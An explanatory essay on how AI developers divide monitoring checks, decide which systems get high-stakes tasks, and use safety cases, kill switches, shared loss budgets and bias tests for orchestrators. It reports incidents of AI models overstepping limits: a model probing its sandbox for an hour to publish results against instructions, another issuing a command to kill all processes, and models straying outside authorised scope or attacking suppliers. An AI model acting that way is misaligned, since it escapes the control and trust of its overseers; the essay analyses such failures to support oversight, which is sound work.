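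Forgetting earlier checks is more realistic when they are poor evidence about an agent's current behavior, as they may be if its instructions and tools have since changed. A developer that keeps no customer data may also be unable to connect one check with the next. In those cases, the square-root rule is a better guide.

The second assumption is that there is one offender, and that the developer wants to find that particular one. Developers often face a different problem, in which many systems occasionally misbehave and the aim is to catch as many bad sessions as possible. Suppose the ten suspect systems misbehave in 0.9 percent of their sessions and the others in 0.1 percent. If the developer reviews 1,000 different sessions, it can expect to catch:

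- 1.8 bad sessions with uniform checking
- 3 with the square-root rule
- 5 with proportional checking
- 9 if it checks only the suspects

In this case, it is best to review the most suspect sessions first, because those checks are the most likely to catch something. If there are fewer than 1,000 suspect sessions, the developer can review all of them and use the rest of its budget elsewhere.

The same is true of a single round of perfect checks, even with one offender, because no check goes to a system that has already been cleared. If the developer in the original example can check only 10 of the 100 systems, once each, checking the ten suspects gives it a 50 percent chance of finding the offender. Checking five suspects and five others gives it a 28 percent chance, and checking ten systems at random gives it a 10 percent chance.

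*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* describes police data in which officers frisked even the people least likely to carry a weapon more than 40 percent of the time. If they had frisked only people with a high probability of carrying one, they would have found almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks, and many fewer of those frisks would have been of racial minorities. Concentrating on the highest risks would have reduced the burden on innocent people in this case because the officers had been searching so many people who posed little risk.

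That result depended on estimating each person's risk well. If the developer's suspicions are wrong, concentrating its checks can be worse than checking uniformly. Suppose the ten suspected systems in Press's problem are no more likely than the others to be the offender. Uniform checking still takes 100 checks on average, while the square-root rule takes 112 and proportional checking takes 164. The square-root rule therefore risks 12 extra checks to save 20 if the suspicions are right, while proportional checking risks 64 extra checks and saves none even when they are right.

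A developer that checked only the ten suspected systems would never find an offender among the other ninety. Its suspicions can easily be wrong, since a proxy may be out of date and incident counts depend partly on how closely the developer was already looking. The square-root rule is a reasonable compromise for a developer that has some grounds for suspicion but little confidence in them.

### Weighting by harm

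So far, every offender has been equally harmful. Suppose instead that system i, if it is the offender, does harm hᵢ for each check the developer makes until finding it. The expected harm is then Σ pᵢhᵢ/qᵢ, which, by the same reasoning as before, is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢhᵢ.

For example, one agent might draft documents while another changes production systems. The drafting agent is four times as likely to be the offender, but the production agent would do 100 times as much harm. If checks are divided in proportion to the square root of likelihood times harm, the drafting agent's weight is √(4 × 1) = 2 and the production agent's is √(1 × 100) = 10, so the production agent should get five times as many checks.

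This is a good argument for basing sampling rates on tools and permissions, as Anthropic does. A developer can usually tell from an agent's permissions how much damage it could do, but the developer's estimate of p may be little better than a guess. A similar argument supports OpenAI's focus on its most capable models, since greater capability raises h even if p stays the same.

The square-root rule can also show what a set of rates implies. Anthropic's 25 percent rate for serious tool calls is 125 times its 0.2 percent rate for other traffic with signs of tool use. If volumes and review costs were equal, the rule would justify that ratio only if p × h were 125², or about 15,600, times as great for the serious calls. A difference that large is conceivable when one action could damage a whole computing cluster and another could only spoil a draft. But the volumes and costs surely differ, and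 Anthropic may have chosen the rates for practical reasons.

If checks on different systems differ in cost, the developer should divide each system's p × h by the cost of checking it before taking the square root. A long coding session that costs four times as much to review as a short one should get half as many checks, if the two are equally suspect and dangerous.

The formula treats harm as building up until the developer finds the offending system. It is less useful when the first bad action does all the damage, because finding the system sooner can't undo it. In that case, the developer has to stop the action before it takes effect. Anthropic has built a classifier for its evaluations that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. Anthropic also asks outside evaluators to monitor a model's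 thinking, actions and network traffic continuously, and to end any run that goes out of scope.

### Why developers keep a random share

The rules above would sometimes leave a system with no checks. thezvi objects to leaving any kind of activity unexamined, however harmless it looks, and recommends giving every output a small random chance of review. Anthropic partly does this by sampling 0.02 percent of all traffic, but it doesn't apply the sampling consistently. Random review also makes it harder for anyone, including an AI system, to be sure that a particular action will escape review.

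A small random share barely slows the search among the suspects, but it gives only limited protection if the offender is not one of them. In Press's problem, suppose the developer divides 95 percent of its checks equally among the ten suspects and spreads the other 5 percent over all 100 systems. If the offender is one of the ten, finding it takes about 10.5 checks on average instead of 10. If it is one of the other ninety, finding it takes 2,000 checks on average, whereas without the random share the developer would never find it. Since the offender is as likely to be among the ninety as among the ten, this developer should spread its checks more widely. A 5 percent share makes more sense for a developer that has good reason to trust its first screen and wants some protection in case the screen is wrong.

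Random checks also measure how much the first screen misses. Flagged cases alone can't show this, because they contain only behaviour the screen recognised. In the earlier example, OpenAI's layer 1 reviewed a random 49,000 of the 980,000 steps that had passed layer 0. If it found three violations among them, the developer could estimate that layer 0 had missed about 60 in total. An estimate based on three cases is imprecise, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 175, or higher if layer 1 also overlooks some violations.

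A developer that found three violations this way could study them and adjust the classifiers to catch similar ones. If it had randomly sampled 0.02 percent of the 980,000 steps, it would have reviewed only 196. If the screen had missed 60 violations, the developer would have had about a 1 percent chance of finding any of them.

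## How high-stakes tasks are assigned

A developer that doubts an AI system can monitor it more closely or give it less dangerous work. To decide whether a system should get a task at all, the developer can compare what a success would gain with what a failure would cost. Suppose a success brings a benefit B, and a serious failure, which happens with probability p, causes a loss L. The expected value of assigning the task is

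(1 − p) × B − p × L

The task is worth assigning when this is positive, which means when

p < B/(B + L)

If a failure loses as much as a success gains, the limit on the failure rate is 50 percent. For a high-stakes task with B = 1 and L = 999, it is 0.1 percent. A system that fails once in 500 tasks has a failure rate of 0.2 percent, twice that limit. Its expected benefit is 0.998 and its expected loss is 1.998, so each assignment loses about 1.0 on average.

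The comparison also depends on what would happen if the system didn't get the task. If a person would do it instead and would also fail one time in 500, with the same loss, using the system doesn't increase the expected loss. Any saving in labour would then justify the assignment.

The rule requires a failure rate, and tests are often better at ranking models than at estimating that rate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company cannot test a model in every situation, so it relies on "proxies", meaning evaluations and observations in more constrained settings. In one of its studies, models that scored better on a test also tended to do better in production. But models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. If a model failed 0.15 percent of the time in such a test but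 0.05 percent in production, a developer with a limit of 0.1 percent would wrongly reject it.

### Choosing the task and the monitoring together

A developer that chose which systems to trust before deciding how to monitor them would reject the system that fails once in 500 tasks, which could be a mistake. Suppose monitoring lowers the value of each task by 0.2 and stops 90 percent of failures before they do damage, and a stopped failure brings neither benefit nor loss. The expected loss from failures then falls from 1.998 to about 0.2 per task. After subtracting the 0.2 for monitoring, the task is worth about +0.6.

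More generally, if a monitor stops a share d of failures at a cost c, the monitored task is worth assigning when

p < (B − c)/(B + (1 − d) × L)

In the example, the monitor raises the limit from 0.1 percent to about 0.79 percent. But the monitor is worth using only if p × d × L is greater than c, which here means a failure rate above about 0.022 percent.

| Failure rate | Value without monitor | Value with monitor | Best choice |
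|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.90 | 0.79 | Assign without monitor |
| 0.05% | 0.50 | 0.75 | Assign with monitor |
| 0.2% | −1.0 | 0.60 | Assign with monitor |
| 1% | −9.0 | −0.21 | Don't assign |

These values depend heavily on how well the monitor works. If it stopped only 60 percent of failures, the value of the system with a 0.2 percent failure rate would be almost exactly zero. If it stopped 90 percent of failures but also 30 percent of successful runs, that system's value would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. If the monitor reviews only a sample of the work, the share of failures it stops falls in proportion.

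A monitor that reviews work only the next day adds to d only if someone can undo the damage, so the best choice also depends on whether there is time to interrupt the task.

### Capable systems with short track records

A more capable system is most useful on hard tasks, but it is usually also the newest and has the shortest track record. Suppose an older system solves 30 percent of the problems in a class and a new one solves 90 percent. Giving up on a problem counts as no loss, while a serious failure still counts as a loss of 999. The older system has completed 30,000 comparable runs without a serious failure, and the new one has completed 300.

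The 95 percent upper bound is too cautious for an expected-value calculation, which needs an average estimate of p. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple one, by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n clean runs, the estimate is 1/(n + 2). The older system's task is then worth about 0.27. The value of the new system's task depends on how long its record is and whether the developer uses the monitor:

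| New system's clean runs | Estimated failure rate | Value without monitor | Value with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.33% | −2.4 | 0.37 |
| 3,000 | 0.033% | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 30,000 | 0.0033% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

With only 300 clean runs, the new system would be a very poor choice without a monitor, but with one it would be slightly better than the older system. After 30,000 clean runs, the monitor costs more than it saves.

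Laplace's rule assumes that every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely before any runs. This is probably too pessimistic for a model trained to respect its permissions. A developer might start from a lower estimate if the model closely resembles one the developer already knows. The 300 runs are full evidence only if they resemble the task in question. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside suppliers during very hard security challenges, and a long record of routine coding would have been little help in predicting those attacks.

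OpenAI faced this problem with an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff limited, monitored access to the model and then saw failures that its earlier tests had missed. In one case, the model had improved on a public benchmark for training small language models. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up in this situation, but the persistence that helped this model solve hard problems led it to spend an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, and it then made the submission.

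OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries cited it. The disclosure seems to have done little harm, though it might have been serious if the model had published something confidential.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures it had observed, and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of a model's actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session until the user reviews it.

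When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed actions, the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill in its computing environment. The severity may have been low because the command could not affect anything else, but it was luck that the command timed out before it had any effect. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed, which is encouraging but again a short record.

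### From research to internal use to release

A developer can let a new model build a record on less dangerous work before trusting it with riskier work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes different safeguards for three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes. When its own staff start to use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, it protects against misuse and misalignment at a much larger scale.

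Internal use can be more dangerous than it sounds. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same post, OpenAI's employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. At that stage OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring, because a sandbox no longer contains the model. A customer's agent might have far fewer permissions, even though its model has passed through more stages before reaching the customer.

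The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for developing and deploying models based on their capability. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the Critical level it requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model. A Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

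This arrangement leaves the final decision to people who also want the model to be useful and profitable. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the advisory group. It also advised evaluating the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after. A month later, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

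Releasing a model in effect assigns it a huge number of tasks at once, most of which the developer will never see. If a model oversteps its authority once in 10,000 tasks, a trial with 1,000 tasks a day would produce an incident about every ten days, while a release with ten million tasks a day would produce about 1,000 incidents daily. A developer could reasonably keep using such a model under supervision but refuse to release it.

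In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI had earlier praised GPT-6 Astra for improving on this trait, so that model's record would have been a poor reason to trust the new version.

### Safety cases for research jobs

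A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

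By November, OpenAI had linked this paperwork to its computing systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop them. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job that runs agents must have a link to an approved safety case. The job gets an identification number from Control Room and sends it with each request for model output. The software that runs the model then checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue. If a monitor or a researcher has stopped the job, or if Control Room is down, the job gets no more output.

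This check doesn't depend on the researcher's own code, which changes often and may contain mistakes. But OpenAI doesn't address the quality of the safety case when it describes the link. A job with a badly argued case would run normally until something went wrong.

After someone decides to stop a job, the model may keep running for up to 35 seconds. An agent that acts every five seconds could take seven more actions before it stops. The agent may also have been misbehaving for much longer before anyone noticed, so Control Room is better at ending a long series of bad actions than at preventing one irreversible action. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no figures on how often Control Room stops jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms, so outsiders can't estimate how much legitimate work it interrupts or what share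 of failures it prevents.

OpenAI has also arranged for outsiders to examine some of the claims on which its safety cases depend. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the plan of Apollo Research, one of four organisations that signed agreements in November. A team of six will spend four months assessing four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions.
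- Strong tests do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The other three claims depend a good deal on the last one, because clean tests and uneventful internal use would be much weaker evidence if a model could plan subversion without leaving visible signs.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons and can choose which employees Apollo speaks to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Apollo's own announcement describes these restrictions. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but also thinks the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo is allowed to publish unfavourable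 findings and explain how any redactions limit its conclusions. That should make the assessment more useful than OpenAI's word alone, though a finding of no subversion will be only as reliable as the records Apollo gets to see.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want similar conditions for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports their proposal that companies should have to show sufficient safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. For the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability increases. Starting there is sensible because a stronger model may raise the benefit of a task while lowering the share of failures that a monitor stops, so upgrading could leave the developer worse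 off.

It is less clear how anyone would measure the limit. OpenAI favours using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

### Caps on irreversible actions

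The assignment rule applies to each task separately. If a thousand agents run on the same model and react to the same event, they may all make the same mistake at once, and the developer may be unable to absorb the combined losses even if it could absorb any one of them.

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) illustrates this with 50 agents that buy supplies for a company. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate $250,000 of losses in a trading day. When a supplier's price jumps, every agent has a good reason to buy immediately. Each order is within its agent's limit, but the total may be far more than the company intended to risk.

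Mohammadi proposes a shared budget for irreversible losses. Before an agent acts, software outside the agent's control estimates how much the company might still lose after any refund or recovery. It charges that amount to the budget and blocks the action if too little remains. In the simulation, companies recovered 75 percent of an order's value on average, but the software charged 52 percent of the value to allow for worse cases. A $20,000 order would use $10,400 of the budget, so the software would allow 24 such orders and block the 25th. On average, the company would lose a total of $120,000 on those 24 orders, a little under half of what it can tolerate.

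Mohammadi ran the simulation 300 times. With only individual limits, losses exceeded the company's tolerance in every run and averaged 2.4 times that amount. With the shared budget, no run exceeded it. The difference grew with the number of agents:

| Number of agents | Average loss with individual limits, as a multiple of tolerance |
|---|---|
| 10 | Within tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 9.7 |
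| 1,000 | 48 |

The shared budget kept losses near half the tolerance at every size. A simpler alternative, which stops all agents once losses reach the limit, worked almost as well if loss reports arrived immediately. When reports were delayed, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance, because the agents had already placed orders that the company couldn't take back.

The cap also blocks some sensible purchases. It let through all the routine orders before the price jump but only 14 percent of those after it, when buying quickly mattered most. People could approve exceptions, but they would get the most requests at that same time.

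The cap is only as good as the software's estimates of possible losses. In the simulation, someone had already worked out how much of each order the company would probably recover. A developer would find it much harder to put a figure on a leaked secret or a damaged reputation. If the software underestimates losses, or treats them as independent when they have a common cause, real losses can exceed the budget even though the recorded total stays within it. Mohammadi regards this as the main unsolved problem. The simulation is good evidence that separate limits don't add up to a safe total, but not that a developer could estimate losses accurately in practice.

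The cap doesn't require the developer to know which agent is untrustworthy. A new model and an old one could draw on the same budget without changing the most the developer expects to lose. A cap is therefore especially useful where track records are short.

### Financial cover instead of trust

Customers often hire a builder they don't know because an insurer has promised to pay if the builder doesn't finish the work. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar arrangements for AI agents. If the customer risks only the agent's fee, a third party holds the fee until someone has checked the work. If the agent must control the customer's money before anyone can check the result, as in currency trading, an underwriter can agree to cover losses in return for a premium. The underwriter may also require the agent's provider to put up collateral.

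Such cover protects the customer but does not make a bad assignment good. Suppose the underwriter charges exactly what it expects to pay out. For a loss of 999 and a failure rate of 0.2 percent, the premium would be about 2.0, twice the benefit of the task, so a sensible customer would not buy it. At a failure rate of 0.05 percent, the premium would be 0.5, less than the benefit. The highest acceptable failure rate is therefore still 0.1 percent. A real underwriter would add its costs and profit to the premium, which lowers that limit.

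A customer who can't judge an agent could learn something from the premium, because the underwriter who sets it has money at stake. But the underwriter faces the developer's original problem. It has little data about a version released last month, and the same fault could lead to claims from thousands of customers in one day. Hua and colleagues don't solve this, because they leave the pricing to each underwriter.

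They count tax filing among the tasks where the customer can lose only the fee, although they note elsewhere that a mistake could bring penalties and audits. A refund of the fee wouldn't cover a penalty. Their scheme focuses on financial losses, and no payout would reverse a leak of medical records. Two of the paper's seven authors work at t54.ai, which hosts the software for the scheme, and another works at a company that runs a marketplace for agents, so all three have an interest in the scheme's adoption.

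### AI systems that delegate to other AI systems

Sometimes an agent called an orchestrator, rather than a person, chooses which AI system gets a task. The orchestrator divides a job into parts, gives them to other agents and combines the results. It has to decide whose work to rely on, and it may see labels such as a model's name or family.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whether such labels affect how much a model trusts others. They gave 12 open-weight models questions that each had one correct answer, drawn from nine sets of tasks. Each model also saw the answers of seven supposed participants, who all chose the same wrong option. The researchers then counted how often the model switched from the answer it had given alone to that wrong option.

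Without labels, this happened 13.3 percent of the time. In other trials, the researchers told the model which group it belonged to and labelled the seven participants as members of the same group or a different one.

| Groups | Adopted own group's wrong answer | Adopted other group's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8%* |
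| Own model family or GPT | 16.4%* | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

*\* Not significantly different from 13.3 percent.*

The label "Group Green" contained no information about anyone's ability, but it reduced the models' agreement with the participants by more than two thirds. When the majority came from the model's own group and one participant from the other group gave the correct answer, the model adopted the wrong answer 21.4 percent of the time, more often than when no one dissented. Labelling the participants as safety-aligned changed how often the models conformed overall but did not remove the preference for their own group.

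The majority was always wrong, so the models that distrusted the other group gave more correct answers. The same distrust would have hurt them if the majority had been right. The experiment shows that the labels influenced the models, but it can't show how much accuracy an orchestrator would lose over a normal mix of right and wrong answers.

An orchestrator can legitimately consider a model's family as a reason to discount agreement between similar agents. Seven agents running on the same model are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement may be worth little more than a single opinion. Agreement between different families is better evidence. An orchestrator that gives more weight to its own family would be most easily persuaded by the weakest evidence, which is agreement within that family.

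Asking the models to reason before answering made most of these effects much smaller. They then adopted the wrong answer only 6.7 percent of the time without labels, 8.1 percent when the majority came from the model's own group, and 5.6 percent when it came from the other group. Neither of the last two rates differed significantly from the first. Orchestrators that reason at length may therefore show little of this bias, but the experiment did not include the large commercial models that companies often use as orchestrators.

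An orchestrator could also develop preferences from experience. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, simulated a workplace in which all the agents ran on the same model with the same instructions. The agents had numbers instead of names, and each had an 80 percent chance of succeeding at any task, so none was better suited to any job than the others. They saw each other's results, talked among themselves, and then judged who was suited to which jobs. In some runs, another agent acted as the boss and assigned tasks based on what had happened so far.

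Guo and Xu measured stereotyping with an index that multiplies the share of an agent's ratings in its highest-scoring job category by the natural logarithm of the number of categories. With their four categories, the index ranges from about 0.35, when ratings are evenly spread, to 1.39, when they all fall in one category. The average was about 0.7 (roughly 50 percent of ratings in one category) when tasks were random and about 0.9 (roughly 65 percent) when an AI boss assigned them.

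Some of this could be chance. An agent that gets four random tasks from four categories will on average have 53 percent of them in its most common category. If the other agents judged it only by the tasks it had done, the index would already be about 0.7. The increase under an AI boss is more interesting, because a boss that keeps giving an agent the same kind of task creates the history that seems to justify the choice. Developers should worry if an orchestrator does this with high-stakes tasks, since one early success might give an ordinary agent a reputation for reliability.

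It is less clear whether AI systems would favour each other over people. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, models gave extra weight to other AI systems but did not significantly discount humans. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 64 agents divide points between members of two arbitrary groups. The agents favoured their own group when both groups consisted of agents, but not when the researchers told them that the other group was human. Neither experiment suggests that AI systems simply side against people, but an orchestrator that gives extra weight to AI systems could still overrule a human reviewer who is right.

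Experiments of this kind can isolate the effect of a label because the researchers change only the label. A deployed orchestrator usually has much more information, such as test results, earlier work and the cost of each agent. This information might outweigh the label, or the label might affect how the orchestrator interprets it. Adopting someone's answer to a multiple-choice question is also different from giving an agent permission to change a production system.

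A developer could test its own orchestrator more directly by offering it two copies of the same agent with identical records, labeling one as a member of the orchestrator's family and the other as a rival's, and swapping the labels at random. If the orchestrator gave 60 of 100 high-stakes tasks to the copy with the family label, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6 percent of the time. A split of 600 out of 1,000 would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

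## How monitoring records change trust, and how they mislead

### Judging a newcomer

A developer that has just installed a new AI system has no record of its conduct, but may have dealt with many similar systems. Liu, Datta and Rzadca (2011), in *Trust beyond reputation*, used this kind of experience to estimate a stranger's trustworthiness. They designed their method, StereoTrust, for online marketplaces, shared storage networks and other settings where strangers often have to rely on each other.

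The evaluator first sorts the parties it already knows into groups by observable traits. A trait is useful if it separates honest parties from dishonest ones. StereoTrust measures this with entropy, which is 0 when a group's members are all honest or all dishonest and 1 when they are evenly split. Suppose half of 100 known systems are honest. If a trait divides them into two groups of 50, one with 45 honest members and the other with 5, the average entropy falls from 1 to 0.47.

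The evaluator then adds up its successful dealings (s) and unsuccessful dealings (u) with each group's members. The group's trust is

(s + 1)/(s + u + 2)

which is Laplace's rule applied to a whole group. Finally, the evaluator averages the groups to which the newcomer belongs, weighting each by its share of the evaluator's past dealings with those groups. A developer could apply this to a new AI system, though Liu and colleagues did not:

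| Group the new system belongs to | Successes | Failures | Group's trust | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems from the same maker | 90 | 10 | 0.89 | 25% |
| Systems with the same tools | 240 | 60 | 0.80 | 75% |

The estimate for the new system is 0.82. Aigner and Cain's formula doesn't specify which group's average to use, and StereoTrust uses all of them. But it weights each group by how often the developer has dealt with it, not by how informative the group is, so a broad group such as "all coding agents" would get a large weight just because it is large. Choosing traits by entropy only partly solves this.

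StereoTrust also doesn't replace the group estimate as direct experience arrives. A simple way to replace it gradually is to treat it as a fixed number of the system's own tasks. If the group estimate of 0.82 counts as ten tasks, the developer starts with 8.2 successes out of 10 and adds the real results. Suppose the system actually succeeds 60 percent of the time. After ten tasks with six successes, the estimate is 14.2/20, or 0.71. After 90 tasks with 54 successes, it is 0.62, and the group estimate has little effect.

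Liu and colleagues tested StereoTrust on Epinions, a website where users reviewed products and rated each other's reviews. They had data on 5,215 users and about five million ratings. The groups were product categories, and a dealing counted as successful if one user rated another's review "very helpful" or "most helpful". They also simulated a more hostile site with 200 users, 40 percent of them dishonest. The table gives the average error in predicted trust, on a scale from 0 to 1.

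| Method | Epinions | Simulation, honest users | Simulation, dishonest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoTrust | 0.101 | 0.131 | 0.259 |
| StereoTrust with other users' opinions | 0.051 | 0.105 | 0.097 |
| Other users' opinions alone* | 0.129 | 0.145 | 0.164 |

*\* On Epinions, only the opinions of users whom the evaluator had found honest.*

The version with opinions splits each group into members who mostly behaved well and members who mostly behaved badly. It then uses other users' experience of the newcomer to judge which set the newcomer resembles more. This version worked best in both tests.

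Group traits alone did much worse at recognising dishonest users, and missing them is the error that matters most for high-stakes work. On Epinions, more than 91 percent of ratings were favourable, so evaluators had seen too few bad reviews to learn which groups wrote them. A developer whose systems rarely fail would have the same difficulty. The simulation may also have favoured StereoTrust more than real conditions would, because the researchers made honest and dishonest users prefer different categories.

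Evaluators with little experience can borrow stereotypes from others. In the simulation, borrowing from sources that had proved accurate produced about 13 percent less error than borrowing from random ones. In *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems*, Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013) also let evaluators share stereotypes and use them to detect bias in the opinions they receive from others. Their 2010 model, as Liu and colleagues describe it, combines a stereotype with the newcomer's reputation, if it has one. Borrowing is riskier if all the sources learned from the same few incidents, because their agreement would then add little evidence.

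### Correcting for unequal monitoring

A deployed system's monitoring record depends on both how the system behaves and how closely the developer looks. Suppose versions A and B each take a million actions and misbehave once in every thousand, so each commits 1,000 violations. The developer reviews 25 percent of A's actions and 0.2 percent of B's, two of the rates that Anthropic has used for internal traffic. The developer would find about 250 violations by A and 2 by B. Anyone who compared only these counts would think A was 125 times worse.

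Dividing each count by its sampling rate corrects the comparison, since 250/0.25 and 2/0.002 are both 1,000. Statisticians call this a Horvitz–Thompson estimate. But it can't supply evidence that the developer never collected. If a version commits V violations and the developer reviews each with probability s, the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the truth) is

√(V × (1 − s)/s)

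| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | 250,000 | 2,000 |
| Violations found, on average | 250 | 2 |
| Estimated total, on average | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard error | 55 | 706 |

The estimate for B can only be a multiple of 500. The developer has a 14 percent chance of finding no violations and estimating zero, and a 14 percent chance of finding at least four and estimating 2,000 or more. If it finds two, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 3,600. To cut the standard error to 200, the developer would have to review about 24,000 of B's actions (2.4 percent) instead of 2,000.

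The correction also requires the right rate. If the monitor misses a fifth of the violations in the actions it reviews, the developer will find 200 violations by A and estimate 800. If the developer uses a better monitor for one version than for the other, the comparison will still be wrong after the division. And if the developer reviewed B's actions only when someone complained, there is no sampling rate to divide by.

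### When records decide where to look next

A misleading record can perpetuate itself if the developer uses it to plan the next round of monitoring. In the example, A has 250 of the 252 recorded violations, or 99.2 percent. If the developer divided its next reviews in proportion to these counts, A would get 99.2 percent of them, the same share as in the first round. On average, the next round would produce the same lopsided record and seem to confirm the first.

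*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this kind of loop in software that decides where police patrol. The paper did not discuss AI systems, but a developer that sends its reviewers wherever they last found violations is in a similar position.

Their model is an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day, a ball is drawn at random and put back, and the only officer goes to the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. Crime in the neighbourhood without an officer adds no balls.

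If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the urn's share of red balls does not come to reflect this, but settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If the rates differ, even if they are 10 and 11 percent, the officer eventually goes only to the neighbourhood with more crime. This happens because the chance of adding a red ball is red's share of the urn multiplied by red's crime rate, so a slightly higher rate leads to a larger share, which leads to more visits and more discoveries.

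Runaway growth can take a very long time, however. A rough calculation that ignores chance suggests that the neighbourhood with the 11 percent rate would need about 300 billion discoveries to reach a 90 percent share, starting from ten balls of each colour. If its rate were double the other's, it would need about 800. When two versions behave almost equally well, early luck is probably a bigger danger to a developer than runaway growth.

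Ensign and colleagues also simulated pairs of neighbourhoods in Oakland, using police records for the starting balls and estimated drug use for the true crime rates. In one pair, the busier neighbourhood should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but its share in the urn model moved towards 100 percent over 1,000 simulated days. Old records expired at 1 percent a day, though they found similar results without expiry.

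Their correction discards a share of the crimes discovered in each neighbourhood equal to that neighbourhood's share of patrols. If 90 percent of patrols go to the red neighbourhood and 10 percent to the black one, the software drops 90 percent of the crimes discovered in the red neighbourhood and 10 percent of those discovered in the black one. If each visit has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime, a thousand visits would produce 90 discoveries in the red neighbourhood and 10 in the black, and the software would keep nine from each. The police could use this correction with a commercial program without modifying the program, because it changes only the input data. When the researchers tried it with PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles used, the predictions fluctuated around the correct share but remained noisy.

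Dividing by the sampling rate serves the same purpose without discarding records, so it is the better choice for a developer that knows its rates. In the example with two versions, discarding records would leave about two violations for each version and lose nearly everything the developer had learned about A.

Reports that don't depend on patrols also help. When residents' reports counted as much as officers' discoveries, the simulated urn came closer to the right division but still didn't reach it. A developer can get similar evidence from customers, who may complain about a version that nobody was monitoring. But the simulation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reports are skewed by area and type of crime. Similarly, customers are more likely to notice a deleted file than a leaked password.

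A developer with accurate rates still has to choose how to divide the reviews. Ensign and colleagues assume that each neighbourhood should get patrols in proportion to its crime, but the square-root rule would spread them more evenly. A developer that used the square-root rule with uncorrected counts would still give A about eleven times as many reviews as B, without good reason.

### Work that a system never gets

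No correction can help if the sampling rate is zero or the developer never assigns the task. Ensign and colleagues point out that hiring software gets performance data only on people who were hired, and that software for predicting reoffending gets data only on prisoners who were released. Similarly, a developer that never gives an AI system high-stakes work gets no results from such work that could raise or lower its trust in the system.

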